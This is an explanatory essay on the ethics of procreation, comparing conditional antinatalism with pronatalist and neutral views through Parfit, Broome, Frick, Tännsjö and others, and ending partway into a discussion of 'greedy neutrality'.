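# Conditional antinatalism: when giving suffering great weight makes having children wrong, and how pronatalist and neutral views answer

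## The question and the terms it needs

Conditional antinatalism is the view that creating a new life is often or usually wrong, but that this would change if certain facts changed, for example if lives contained less suffering or if each new person did less harm to others. It is a position in the ethics of procreation, the part of moral philosophy that deals with whether and when people may create new people. One argument for it gives suffering a heavy weight, so that it takes more than one unit of happiness to make up for one unit of misery. Other arguments don't need this weight and start from the harm that new people do to others or the risk that a life will go badly. Three other positions compete with conditional antinatalism, and a single imaginary couple can introduce all four.

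*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), which shaped much of the later debate, describes a couple deciding whether to have another child. They know that they would love the child, that the child's life would be well worth living, and that the child's existence would not on balance be worse for other people. Their own reasons for and against are evenly matched, with a career on one side and the pleasures of a larger family on the other. Some people think the couple have a moral reason to have the child, because an extra life worth living makes the world better, and that this reason may decide the matter. This is the pronatalist view, on which creating a person with a good life is in itself morally good, and perhaps a duty. On the neutral view, creating such a person is in itself neither morally good nor bad, so the couple have no moral reason to have the child and may as well decide by tossing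 a coin.

Parfit stopped at those two answers, but antinatalists give two more. An unconditional antinatalist thinks the couple would do wrong, or at least harm the child, however well his life went. A conditional antinatalist need not object to this couple, because Parfit stipulated that the child flourishes and the neighbours lose nothing, and the conditional verdict depends on those facts. Actual couples have no such guarantee, so a pronatalist and a conditional antinatalist could agree about Parfit's couple and disagree about nearly every real birth.

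### The everyday rule

Most people assume, without consulting a theory, that having a child is good, or at least neutral, unless there is some special problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012, last revised October 2025), many people regard procreation as an exercise of personal autonomy that "requires no special justification". Philosophers who argue without religious premises mostly debate when having children is impermissible, and seldom whether anyone is obliged to have them.

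The rule has familiar exceptions. In Parfit's case of the Wretched Child, a woman knows that any child of hers will never develop, will live only a few years, and will suffer pain that doctors cannot wholly relieve. Parfit thought it clearly wrong for her to conceive him, mostly because of what his life would be like. The real example philosophers cite most often is Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder that destroys the nervous system in early childhood.

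Cases like these don't refute the rule, because it already allows for them. An argument against the rule has to apply to ordinary births, in which healthy, competent parents have a child they want and can feed. It might rest on the claim that every human life, however good, contains something that is enough to make creating it wrong. Or it might rest on factual claims: that ordinary lives go worse than the people living them believe, that an ordinary child does more harm to other people and animals than the parents think, or that every child has a small chance of a terrible life, a risk parents may not take on someone else's behalf. The argument must also establish that its reason against having children is strong enough to defeat the reasons on the parents' side.

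The labels in the literature do not quite match this division. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, define antinatalism broadly, as the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes "local" antinatalism, directed at particular people in particular circumstances, from "global" antinatalism, opposed to procreation in general. Opposition to all procreation because of the environmental damage it causes is global on that scheme, but it is also conditional, because the objection would lapse if people learned to live without doing the damage.

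### Judging a life

Asking whether a life is good enough to create requires a notion of how well it goes as a whole. This is usually called lifetime welfare, or "lifetime wellbeing" in Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005), and it covers all the good and bad in a life for the person who lives it. Philosophers can use the notion while disagreeing about what the good and bad consist of. One who counts only pleasure and pain and another who also counts accomplishments can both ask whether a painter who spent ten years in chronic pain and forty in absorbing work had a good life overall.

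The zero level is the lifetime welfare above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. Bayne (2010), in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, put it roughly where there is reason to think that a life's goods will defeat its harms. We can place a life above or below this level without imagining what not existing would be like. Parfit compared this to a dying man who has said his farewells and can decide whether he wants to go through what lies before him without imagining what it is like to be dead.

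Two very different lives can both be just above zero. Parfit mentioned one with enough ecstasies to make its agonies seem just worth enduring, and one that is drab throughout. With invented numbers, the turbulent life might hold 100 units of happiness and 95 of suffering, and the drab life 5 of happiness and almost no suffering. If the units trade one for one, both lives come to about 5. If each unit of suffering counts double, the drab life stays at about 5 while the turbulent one drops to minus 90. Whether a life is above or below zero therefore depends on a moral judgement about suffering as well as on what happens in the life.

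A life worth starting differs from a life worth continuing, partly because the first judgement covers the whole life and the second covers only what remains. Suppose a girl's first eighteen years are so dreadful that their value is minus 50, and the rest of her life will be worth plus 30. Her whole life comes to minus 20, so anyone who knew this beforehand would have had good reason, for her sake, not to create it. At eighteen, though, the rest of her life is well worth having. Conversely, a life of sixty good years and a wretched final month is worth starting but, at the very end, not worth continuing.

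Some philosophers set a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one. Benatar, the best-known unconditional antinatalist, used the example of a missing limb. Hardly anyone thinks a life without a limb is worth ending, yet he claimed that most people think it better not to create somebody who will lack one. He concluded that ending a life needs a stronger justification than declining to start it. Bayne, who defends a single standard, doubted that the example shows this. People who want a higher standard have trouble saying what it should be. One proposal, that every child should have a normal chance of a good life, might well make it wrong to have a large share of the world's children. Bayne also suspected that people confuse the thought that this life is not worth creating with the thought that the parents should have created a different child instead. That suspicion is reasonable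 where the parents could have had another child. Where the choice is this child or none, people's reactions to disability differ, and Benatar's example is less convincing.

The judgment that a life should not be started does not by itself imply that an existing life should end. A woman of eighteen has plans and people who would grieve for her, while a child nobody has conceived has neither. When Broome wrote of "subtracting" a person from the population, he specified that he meant not creating someone, since removing an existing person is killing. It is less clear that every antinatalist can keep the two judgments apart. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) treats it as unresolved whether Benatar's position implies that death is better than continued life. It examines the two ideas Benatar uses to deny this: that death deprives a person of the good things in life,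 and that it annihilates the person.

### Judging an act

Parfit used the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 to separate judgements about whether outcomes are better or worse from judgements about whether people or their acts are wrong. The earthquake made the world worse without anyone acting wrongly. An act can also be wrong and still have a better outcome. In another of his examples, a careless driver causes a man to lose his leg, and the missing leg later keeps the man out of a war in which he would have died. The driver is still to blame, even though the crash turned out better for the victim.

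Much confusion about having children comes from not separating what is worse from what is wrong. A pronatalist may believe that a childless couple leave the world slightly worse than they could have made it, but do nothing wrong, because morality does not demand so large a sacrifice for a better total. "Neutral" can likewise mean either that an act is neither required nor forbidden, or that its result is neither good nor bad. Broome chose the second meaning, and the neutral view defined above is also about value. Antinatalists mostly speak of wrongness. Concluding that an act is wrong because its result is worse takes a further premise, and Broome was right to call that connection contentious.

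A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act to some extent, though other reasons may outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend has a pro tanto reason to go, but if he comes upon an injured cyclist on the way, his reason to stop and help outweighs it. What he ought to do overall depends on all the reasons together.

Broome and Morton (1994), in *The Value of a Person*, considered a couple who stay childless because their own lives will go better that way, although their child's life would have been good. Few people think the couple act wrongly. One explanation is that the good life they could have created gave them a reason to have the child, but their own interests justifiably outweighed it. The other, which the paper offers as the common intuition, is that there was no such reason. The couple's choice is permissible on both explanations, so their case cannot show which is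 right. Parfit's couple are more useful because their own reasons cancel out, so their interests would not outweigh a moral reason to have the child, if there is one.

A pronatalist can grant that the toothaches and bereavements of an ordinary life count pro tanto against creating it, and still hold that its joys count for more. Conditional antinatalism makes the stronger claim that, in many or most actual circumstances, the reasons against creating a life outweigh the reasons for it.

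Those reasons can concern the new person or everyone else. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, called effects on the new person direct and effects on everyone else indirect. He wrote that a couple who somehow knew their son would bring peace to the world would have a good reason to have him, but one unrelated to his own happiness. The indirect effects he listed also included pressure on the food supply, the loss of solitude in crowded places, and the concert halls that a sparse population cannot maintain. The two kinds of effect need separate accounts because one is often good when the other is bad. For example, a child may have an excellent life but be a heavy burden on others. The pronatalist and neutral views concern the new life itself, so someone who holds either can still oppose a particular birth because of its effects on other people.

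### The person who might not exist

When a benefit isn't provided, someone usually goes without it. If Parfit's couple decide against having the child, nobody goes without, because the child never exists. Narveson argued that even when a child is born, the birth itself increases nobody's happiness, leaving aside effects on others. The child is happy, but his happiness has not increased, because there was no earlier or alternative level for it to rise from.

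Parfit thought that one could accept this and still say that the child benefits. Being born is not *better for* him than the alternative, since never existing would not have been worse for him, but it may still be *good for* him. If doctors benefit a baby by saving his life a moment after it begins, Parfit saw no compelling reason to deny that the beginning of his life benefits him too. He offered this as a defensible belief rather than a proof, and he limited it to people who actually exist. On his account, merely possible people lose nothing by never becoming actual.

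The same puzzle arises with misery. If the woman in Parfit's other case decides not to conceive the Wretched Child, no child exists to benefit from her decision. Almost everyone still believes that the misery he would suffer gives her a strong reason not to conceive him. Anyone who agrees has to say whether the happiness the other boy would enjoy gives a matching reason to conceive that boy, and if not, why not.

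### Where the debate came from

The modern argument began as a defence of utilitarianism, the theory that people should promote the general happiness. Critics had objected that utilitarians must want as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. Narveson answered in 1967 that the theory requires people to increase the happiness of those who exist, and that having children is "normally a matter of moral indifference", although there is a duty not to have a child who would foreseeably be miserable. Vetter (1969), in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, agreed that the basic utilitarian principle breaks down here. He added further axioms and concluded that, as far as the potential child is concerned, it is morally preferable to have no children at all, and that this recommendation holds even after counting the parents' interests.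 Vetter (1971) returned to the subject in a two-page piece, *Utilitarianism and new generations*. Narveson (1973), in *Moral problems of population*, then wrote the still-quoted slogan about being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

In 1984 Parfit asked what theory could explain why there is a reason not to have a Wretched Child but no reason to have a Happy Child. Philosophers now call this pattern the Procreation Asymmetry. He also showed that choices about when to conceive, and about public policy over generations, determine which people will ever exist, so a choice can have bad effects without being worse for anyone. Benatar first published his own argument in 1997 and developed it in his 2006 book, *Better Never to Have Been*. He maintained that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good while the absence of pleasure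 is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Narveson, by contrast, advised in a later essay reviewing his papers on population that people who can afford children should by and large have them, or not, as it suits them.

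## The pronatalist view: creating good lives is good

Almost everyone agrees that a Wretched Child's misery would be a strong reason not to conceive him. Pronatalists think a flourishing child's happiness is the same kind of reason to conceive that child, and surveys suggest that many people agree. The philosopher William MacAskill defended this view in "Is It Good to Make Happy People?", a chapter of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He thought that any argument showing that it is bad to create a life of suffering would equally show that it is good to create a flourishing one.

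The economists Spears and Geruso put the same idea in the slogan "more good is better" in *After the Spike*, their 2025 book about falling birth rates. They ask readers to imagine that half the people they know and love had never existed. Nobody would miss those people, because nobody would have heard of them, but anyone who compares that world with the actual one is surely glad of the extra lives. The comparison is moving, but it doesn't separate how good our friends' lives are for them from how good they are for us. Also, people who are glad of their friends don't usually mourn the friends they would have had if more people had been born.

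MacAskill argued more directly against the neutral view. He compared having a child who would have a good life but suffer from migraines with having a different child who would be free of them and so better off. It would be better to have the child without migraines. But if adding either child were exactly neutral, each outcome would be as good as having no child, and so the two would be equally good. Adding at least one of the children must therefore make the world better or worse. This counts against exact neutrality but does not quite establish the pronatalist view, because someone could hold that adding the child with migraines makes the world slightly worse and adding the other child is neutral.

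These arguments are all about the new life itself. Pronatalists often make two further claims. One is that new people benefit everyone else by contributing ideas, caring for the old and sharing costs. The other is that people have a duty to have children, not just a reason to. Someone can accept any one of the three claims and reject the others, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

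### Adding up lives

The simplest theory behind the claim about the life itself is totalism, the view that a population is better the greater its sum of welfare. In *Population Ethics*, an online textbook chapter that MacAskill co-wrote, the value of a population is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Two populations in the chapter come out equal:

100 people × 10 units each = 1,000 units

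200 people × 5 units each = 1,000 units

If someone with a lifetime welfare of 5 joins either population, and nobody else gains or loses, the total rises to 1,005. Giving 5 more units to an existing person would have raised it by the same amount. Totalists compare the total welfare of whole worlds, so they don't need the disputed idea that a child benefits from being created.

Totalists also condemn some births. A person with a lifetime welfare of minus 5 would lower the total from 1,000 to 995, so a totalist needs no special rule to explain why conceiving the Wretched Child makes things worse. A birth can also lower the total when the child's own life is good. If the child's welfare is 5 and the birth lowers other people's welfare by 8, the world is worse by 3. MacAskill and his co-authors treat it as an open factual question whether the population is already so large that one more person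 lowers the total.

The third factor is how happiness and suffering combine within a life. A totalist who counted suffering double would oppose creating Parfit's life of ecstasies and agonies, because that weighting puts it below the zero level. If most actual lives were like that, this totalist would be a conditional antinatalist. To conclude that ordinary births are good, a totalist therefore also needs a view about how lives go and how much their suffering counts.

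### The Repugnant Conclusion

On totalism, a gain in numbers can make up for any loss in quality of life, so long as the lives stay above the zero level. Ten billion people at welfare 90 each have a total welfare of 900 billion. A trillion people at welfare 1 each have a total of one trillion, so by this view their world is better, even though their lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is the most prominent objection to totalism.

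Some totalists accept the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö (2002) did so in *Why we ought to accept the repugnant conclusion*, and he later defended it for a general audience in *Here's the Philosophy Essay Vox Found Too Upsetting to Publish*. He asked readers to imagine a small, very happy population that lives well and then dies out, and a huge one whose lives are only just worth living but which continues for billions of years. He thought we would find the small population selfish. Perhaps we would, but the two populations differ in whether humanity continues as well as in the number and quality of lives. We may be disapproving of people who let humanity end, and that disapproval may be little evidence of whether many mediocre lives are better than fewer excellent ones.

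Tännsjö's other defence was that the huge population might live much as we do. A typical life has ups and downs and may end with only slightly more happiness than unhappiness, so a life barely worth living could resemble that of an affluent person today. *Population Ethics* makes a related point, that people picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Influential examples encourage this, such as a life whose only goods are muzak and potatoes, which some philosophers think is not worth living at all. The chapter adds that people have a poor grasp of very large numbers and may imagine themselves living in one of the two worlds, which would bias them towards the one with better lives.

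This defence of totalism creates a problem for pronatalists, because the better a life at the zero level is, the fewer actual lives are above it. Tännsjö's case for having children assumes that most people are, on balance, happy. But his defence of the Repugnant Conclusion allows that a typical life may have only a small surplus of happiness, and that many lives may contain more unhappiness than happiness. If so, giving suffering modest extra weight would put the typical life below zero, and totalism would then count against ordinary births.

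Parfit's mere addition paradox is a better defence, because it starts from premises that people who dislike totalism tend to accept. Suppose a world has 100 people with a welfare of 10, and we add 100 others with a welfare of 6, who harm nobody and are glad to be alive. It is hard to see how this makes things worse. Suppose we then replace everyone with 200 people with a welfare of 9. The total and average are both higher and nobody is worse off than anyone else, so this looks like an improvement. The world of 200 people at 9 therefore seems better than the world of 100 people at 10. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to an enormous population of lives barely worth living. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion must reject one of the steps, and those who reject the addition have to explain what was bad about creating 100 people with good lives.

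One way to reject it is to subtract a fixed amount, called a critical level, from each person's welfare before adding the results. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, compared one person at a welfare of 5 with three people at 2. A totalist gets totals of 5 and 6 and prefers the world with three people. With a critical level of 4, the totals are 1 and minus 6, so the world with one person is better.

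On this view, however, adding people with good lives can make the world worse, sometimes by more than adding someone with a terrible life would. If the critical level is 4, adding ten people with a welfare of 2 lowers the value of the population by 20, while adding one person with a welfare of minus 10 lowers it by only 14. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. It is also a problem for antinatalists who think a life must be better than merely worth living to be worth starting, because a critical level is one way of stating that idea.

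Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that any theory avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion must reject at least one highly plausible principle about populations. This doesn't make totalism true, but it means the Repugnant Conclusion alone is a weak reason to prefer a rival theory.

### Adding miserable lives as well

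The objection is harder to answer if the larger population includes people in agony. The first world again has ten billion people with a welfare of 90. The second has ten billion people at minus 90, whose lives are torment, and two trillion people at 1. Total welfare is 900 billion in the first world and 1.1 trillion in the second, so a totalist must judge the second world better. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

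Insisting that a life barely worth living is still a good one doesn't help much here, because the objection is now about the ten billion tormented people, who gain nothing from the existence of the others. A totalist could respond by counting negative welfare more heavily. If it counted double, the second world would need more than 2.7 trillion people with barely good lives to be better than the first, instead of more than 1.8 trillion. The problem remains under any finite weight, because enough barely good lives would still outweigh the torment. A lexical threshold, a depth of suffering that no amount of happiness can make up for, would solve it, but a totalist who adopted one would no longer be simply adding up welfare.

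In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Magnus Vinding objected that MacAskill's book does not address whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. MacAskill replied that he discusses the balance of happiness and suffering in his next chapter, where he allows that a unit of pain may deserve more weight than a unit of pleasure. He added that the question does not strictly belong to population ethics, since it arises even when the same people exist whatever we do. That is correct, but whether having children is good still depends on the answer, because some of the children in any large number of births will have terrible lives. Even if it is good to make happy people, it may not be good overall to have a generation of children.

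### What extra people give to everyone else

In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, Ord (2014) complained that population ethics often concentrates on the downsides of having more people and ignores the benefits. One of his examples was information goods, such as vaccine formulas and songs, which need to be invented only once however many people use them. A larger population has more potential inventors, and each invention helps more people.

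Spears and Geruso built much of their book on this point. They illustrate it with Kangaroo Mother Care, a method of caring for underweight newborns that began in Colombia in 1978. Others refined it over the following decades, and it now saves babies in a hospital in India that Spears's charity supports. They argue that facts do not get used up, but that some may never be discovered if there are fewer people. A large population also makes specialised goods possible, because enough customers want the same thing.

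The book compares two futures. In one, the population peaks at about ten billion within a few decades and then shrinks without end, because people keep having too few children to replace themselves. The number of births already peaked in 2012, at 146 million. In the other, the population falls for a while and then levels off. Spears and Geruso think the second future would be better overall, but they decline to name an ideal population size. Their argument supports avoiding endless decline but does not show that the population should grow.

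*Public goods and procreation* (Anomaly, 2014) describes children as public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for them. Parents bear most of the cost of raising a child, but the benefits spread widely. The grown child pays taxes that support strangers in old age, and adds to the specialisation that makes modern medicine possible by, for example, letting an oncologist know almost nothing about urology.

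Anomaly admitted that some people burden others more than they benefit them, and concluded that what matters is who has children and how they raise them, not how many children there are. He also discussed genetic selection and listed eugenics among the paper's keywords. His conclusion shows a weakness in judging births only by their benefits to others. By that standard, the birth of a happy person who will need lifelong care counts as a loss. Totalists also count that person's happiness, so they may well welcome the birth.

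Conditional antinatalists and people who hold the neutral view can both accept all these benefits to others. Conditional antinatalists would weigh them against the harms that new people do to animals and the climate.

### From a reason to a duty

Tännsjö drew the most demanding conclusion, writing "You should have kids because it's your moral duty to do so". He argued that most people's lives are happy on balance, that we have a duty to maximise happiness, and that we therefore have a duty to make the world as populous as we can without endangering humanity's future. In practice, he asked people only to take "all easy measures", such as registering with a sperm bank or having another child when they can take care of it, without creating lives that are not worth living or making existing lives so bad that they are no longer worth living.

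He defended the duty by attacking what he called actualism, the view that an act is wrong only if some actual person can complain of it. Actualism implies that Adam and Eve could permissibly have remained childless, although billions of happy people would then never have lived. It also implies that a person does nothing wrong by having a baby at 15 rather than a different, better-off baby at 35, since the first baby is glad to be alive and the second never exists to complain. The case of the two babies is persuasive, but it concerns which child to have, and someone can agree that it is better to wait until 35 and still see nothing wrong with having no child at all. Adam and Eve do choose between having children and having none, but all of human history depends on their choice, which is not true of an ordinary couple's.

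Even if creating a happy person is good, people have a duty to do it only if they must do as much good as possible. In *The No Duty No Good Fallacy*, the philosopher Richard Chappell criticised people who infer that creating happy people has no value because there is no duty to do it. Nobody would deny that saving dialysis patients is good on the grounds that we would then all have to donate a kidney. Chappell rejects a duty to have children because he thinks pregnancy alone, even without raising the child, is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney.

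Smilansky (1995) takes an intermediate position in *Is There a Moral Obligation to Have Children?*, arguing that under certain conditions many people are under some moral requirement to try to have and raise children. He thought a strict obligation was rare, and that more often there are moderate considerations in favour of having children, which are close to pro tanto reasons. Anomaly credits Smilansky with the fairness argument that people with widely valued qualities who decline to have children are free riding on similar people who do, because they enjoy the results without sharing the burden. That argument supports a duty to contribute something, but not obviously by having a child, since a childless person can teach or pay more tax.

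Other arguments for a duty to have children appeal to the needs of people who will exist anyway. Gheaus (2015), in *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?*, argued that people are collectively responsible for having enough children to prevent great harm from depopulation. If people stopped having children voluntarily, she thought, states could legitimately offer incentives and perhaps use coercion, though with significant moral drawbacks. Plackovic (2022), in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate*, a master's thesis that Gheaus supervised, derived a similar duty from the collective duty to meet basic needs. His argument does not add up different people's welfare or assume that anyone benefits from being created, though both moves would make pronatalism easier to defend. So a duty to have children can be defended without totalism. But this duty is weaker than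 Tännsjö's, because it gives nobody a reason to have a child once enough other people are having them.

Any such duty would fall mainly on women. The blog post *The Repugnant Conclusion Is Aptly Described* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2015) criticizes Tännsjö's essay for speaking of "I" and "we" having children when the person who becomes pregnant is a "she", and for ignoring the health risks of pregnancy and the unequal burden of childcare. This is a serious objection to Tännsjö, who asks only whether extra children are easy to have, without saying for whom. It has less force against Chappell, who denies the duty because of what pregnancy and parenthood demand.

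A critic whom Chappell had cited replied that moralised views of procreation have helped to subordinate women, and that a movement that teaches people to see having children as morally good may do so again, whether or not anyone speaks of a duty. Chappell answered that people should keep the true claim that having children is good and reject the bad inference that they should be pressured to have them. Whether the public would accept the first without the second is a political question that a philosophical distinction can't settle.

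### The public argument in 2025 and 2026

Falling birth rates brought the question into politics, where moral and economic arguments often appeared together. Spears and Geruso made the moral claim that it is better for more good lives to be lived. They also made an economic claim, summarised on the After the Spike website, that the fiscal strain of an ageing population matters but the innovation a shrinking world could lose matters even more. Governments relied on economic reasons. In 2025 China introduced a yearly payment to parents for each child under three, as its population shrank and aged. The American vice-president, JD Vance, made an appeal that sounded more moral in January 2025, when he told an anti-abortion rally that he wanted more babies in the United States and called children blessings. Policies to raise a nation's birth rate usually aim at that nation's future, and neither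 government was arguing from totalism, on which a happy child counts equally wherever it is born.

Bruenig (2025), in *The Fertility Question*, described the difficulty this creates for liberals. If the number of births is a matter of social concern, some people may conclude that the public should have a say in whether a particular woman has a child, which he called "repulsively illiberal and anti-feminist". According to Bruenig, the writer Nathan Robinson avoids this by denying that low fertility matters morally at all. Spears and Geruso instead insist that whether to become a parent must be a free choice. They point out that pregnancy is legally a free choice in both France and South Korea, yet the French birth rate is more than twice the South Korean. They argue that people's choices depend on how hard their society makes it to raise children, so societies are responsible for making parenting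 easier. In the July 2026 paperback of their book, they still admitted that nobody yet knows how to stabilise a shrinking population.

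## The neutral view, and the charge that it leads to antinatalism

People who hold the neutral view count a new person's effects on others, but leave out that person's own happiness. In Narveson's slogan, we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Pronatalists disagree, because they think a good life improves the world by being good for the person who lives it.

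Broome calls this attitude the intuition of neutrality. He is drawn to it but ultimately rejects it, and he thinks it shapes judgements that seem unrelated to having children. When economists value a safer road, they count the extra years of life it gives to people who would have died on it. They don't count the lives of those people's children and later descendants, although the descendants will generally enjoy far more wellbeing than the survivors gain. A shortage of resources can't explain the omission, because the survivors use resources too, and nobody treats that as a reason to let them die.

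Hardly anyone extends this neutrality to lives that go badly, such as the Wretched Child's. Adding that exception gives the Procreation Asymmetry. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, separates two versions of it. The normative version is about our reasons for and against creating people, and is the pattern that Parfit set out to explain. The evaluative version is about outcomes. Other things equal, creating a miserable life makes the world worse, while creating a happy one does not make it better. Some defences of the normative version fail for the evaluative one.

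### Why misery might count when happiness doesn't

One explanation is that an act is wrong only if somebody could complain of it. In the working paper *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) imagines a button that makes a person pop into existence without helping or harming anyone else. Eve would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, while Zeke would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Not pressing the button for Eve gives nobody a grievance, since she never exists, but pressing it for Zeke creates a man with a very serious grievance.

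Thornley finds this way of thinking deeply appealing but incomplete. The Procreation Asymmetry covers a choice between creating one person and creating nobody, and leaves open what to do when we could create several people, or when a new person would help or harm existing ones. The explanation also relies on an asymmetry of its own, because it counts Zeke's complaint but not the gratitude Eve would feel. Pummer concedes this but replies that the explanation is a compelling way to think about wrongness. It would certainly be odd to call an act wrong only because it left nobody grateful. The explanation is weaker as an account of outcomes. If Zeke's life makes the world worse because it is bad for Zeke, it is hard to see why Eve's life shouldn't make the world better because it is good for her.

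Frick thinks our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing, and that philosophers have been wrong to treat wellbeing as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He finds the same conditional structure in promising. A woman who has promised to water her neighbour's plants has a reason to water them. She has no reason to make promises just to have more of them to keep, but she does have a reason not to make a promise she knows she will break. Her reason is to ensure that if she makes a promise, she keeps it, and she can comply by keeping her promises or by making none. Similarly, prospective parents have a reason to ensure that any child they have has a life worth living. They comply by having a happy child or by staying childless, and fail only by having a miserable one.

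Frick's account is elegant, but philosophers have raised several objections since he published it as an article in 2020. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider it more plausible than earlier attempts, but argue that it relies on a further asymmetry, which Frick leaves unexplained and which in effect reaffirms the first. Aaron (2022) argues that the comparison with promising breaks down. A pronatalist can more simply agree that any child we create ought to have a good life, and add that we also have a reason to create children who will. The comparison with promises rules out this extra reason only if we already think that happy lives, like kept promises, have no value that would justify bringing them about. Frick offers no decisive argument against people who find the extra reason obvious, and he doubts that one would be easy to find when the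 disagreement is so fundamental.

### What "neutral" can mean

Both explanations concern our reasons, whereas Broome asked whether neutrality makes sense as a claim about value. "Neutral" can't mean "equally good", because a fair life and an excellent life would then each be exactly as good as no life, and so as good as each other. MacAskill made the same point with his example of the child with migraines.

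Broome repairs the neutral view by treating adding the person and not adding her as incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with a mother who desperately needed him and leaving to join the Free French Forces. Perhaps neither choice was better, but they were not equal either, because a slightly safer crossing to Britain would not have settled the matter. Likewise, adding someone with a fair life and adding someone with an excellent life can each be incommensurate with adding no one, even though the excellent life is better than the fair one. MacAskill's argument does not count against this kind of neutrality.

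Broome's neutral range is the set of levels of lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Unlike a critical level, it covers many levels of welfare. Its lower end is presumably the zero level. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, thinks there is strong pressure to put it exactly there, because otherwise adding some lives that are good for the people living them would make the world worse. The range may have no upper end, as defenders of the Procreation Asymmetry believe, or it may stop somewhere, so that adding an extraordinarily good life improves the world.

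### The charge

If adding good lives is neutral and adding bad lives is bad, then any group of births large enough to include one miserable person seems to make the world worse. Suppose 1,000 births lead to 990 lives at a welfare of 50 and 10 lives at minus 50. A totalist adds 49,500 for the good lives, subtracts 500 for the bad ones, and concludes that the births make the world better. Anyone who accepts the evaluative version of the asymmetry seems to have only the minus 500 to count. Making the good lives better or more numerous does not change that total, and cutting the bad lives from ten to one still leaves it negative.

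The philosopher Nils Holtug drew this conclusion in 2004. He imagined people who would be equally happy whether they carried on the human race or let it end by having no children. Among the billions who might follow them, a few would surely be miserable, and "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing", so it would be better to let humanity end. This antinatalism would be conditional, because the objection to having children would lapse if every life were worth living, though no large society has ever met that condition. The argument also doesn't require giving suffering special weight. Someone who thinks a unit of happiness fully makes up for a unit of pain within one life would still reach the same conclusion, so long as one person's happiness counts for nothing against another person's misery.

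In *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, Pettersson (2013) found the same problem in a single birth. Eve and Frank (a different Eve from the one in the button example) are deciding whether to have a child, Doris. Her life would be within the neutral range, so her own welfare gives them no moral reason either way. But Doris will probably have children, and so will they, and eventually some of her descendants will have lives that are not worth living. Their misery is a reason against having Doris, and the happiness of her other descendants can't outweigh it because that happiness gives no reason in favour of having her.

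The case is more complicated if we ask who would exist instead of Doris. The man she would have married may have children with another woman, and their descendants may fare worse than Doris's would have. Eve and Frank would then have a reason to have Doris, though they can hardly know whose descendants would fare worse. Still, they can't call the choice morally optional by appealing to neutrality alone, because they have significant reasons against having Doris and would need other considerations to outweigh them. Pettersson leaves open whether other considerations could.

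He suggests that couples might escape this conclusion if the asymmetry applies only to the people we ourselves bring into existence, and not to everyone who wouldn't exist if we had acted otherwise. Eve and Frank create Doris, but her great-grandson exists because of many choices by other people, and we wouldn't ordinarily say that Eve and Frank created him. This is a plausible account of what the couple is responsible for. It doesn't help with the evaluative version, since a miserable great-grandson makes the world worse no matter who is responsible for him. It also doesn't address the chance that Doris's own life will be bad, which Pettersson excludes by stipulation.

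This way out also seems to fail when governments or researchers make the choice. Suppose a disease is making everyone infertile. Scientists can find a cure, which would let humanity continue for many thousands of years, mostly with good lives. Pettersson compares the scientists to a fertility clinic that tests a treatment carelessly, so that many of the resulting children have injuries that make their lives not worth living. We would hold the clinic responsible for bringing those children into existence, so it seems we should also hold the scientists responsible for the miserable people in later centuries. Those people's misery would then be a reason not to find the cure.

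The comparison is imperfect because we blame the clinic partly for negligence. Better testing would have prevented the injuries, but however careful the scientists were, they could not cure infertility in a way that ensured all the descendants would be happy. Pettersson also doubts that common sense would favour letting the disease run its course. He suggests that people may be entitled to give extra weight to the interests of those alive now, or that the asymmetry in common sense is weaker than philosophers suppose.

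The weaker asymmetry, as Frick describes it, holds that we have reasons to create people with good lives, but much weaker ones than our reasons not to create people with bad lives. McMahan, who named the Procreation Asymmetry in 1981, also favours a weaker asymmetry in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), a reply to Christopher Belshaw's argument that the reasons behind the Procreation Asymmetry make it wrong to create even good lives. The weaker asymmetry easily avoids the charge, because among the 1,000 births the good lives need to count for only a little more than one per cent of their full value to outweigh the ten bad ones. But anyone who gives good lives even that much weight has given up the neutral view for a modest pronatalist one.

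### Greedy neutrality

There is another answer, which keeps the neutral view intact. Holtug's argument assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Frick named this assumption the Decomposition Principle in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). It would be hard to deny if adding a good life left the value of the world exactly where it was. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, argues that people who accept the Procreation Asymmetry have independent grounds for rejecting it, because on their view a good life is incommensurate with no life. He compares three populations, in which each number is one person's lifetime welfare:

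A = (5)

B = (5, 1, 1)

C = (5, −1, 5)

B is A with two extra people whose lives are worth living, so on the neutral view A is not better than B. C contains the same three people as B, but the second is worse off by 2 and the third is better off by 4, so C is plausibly better than B. If A were better than C, it would therefore also be better than B, which the neutral view rules out. So A is not better than C. Yet C differs from A only in having one more life not worth living, which is bad, and one more good life, which is neutral. The good life has therefore stopped the bad life from making C worse than A, even though it has not made C better.

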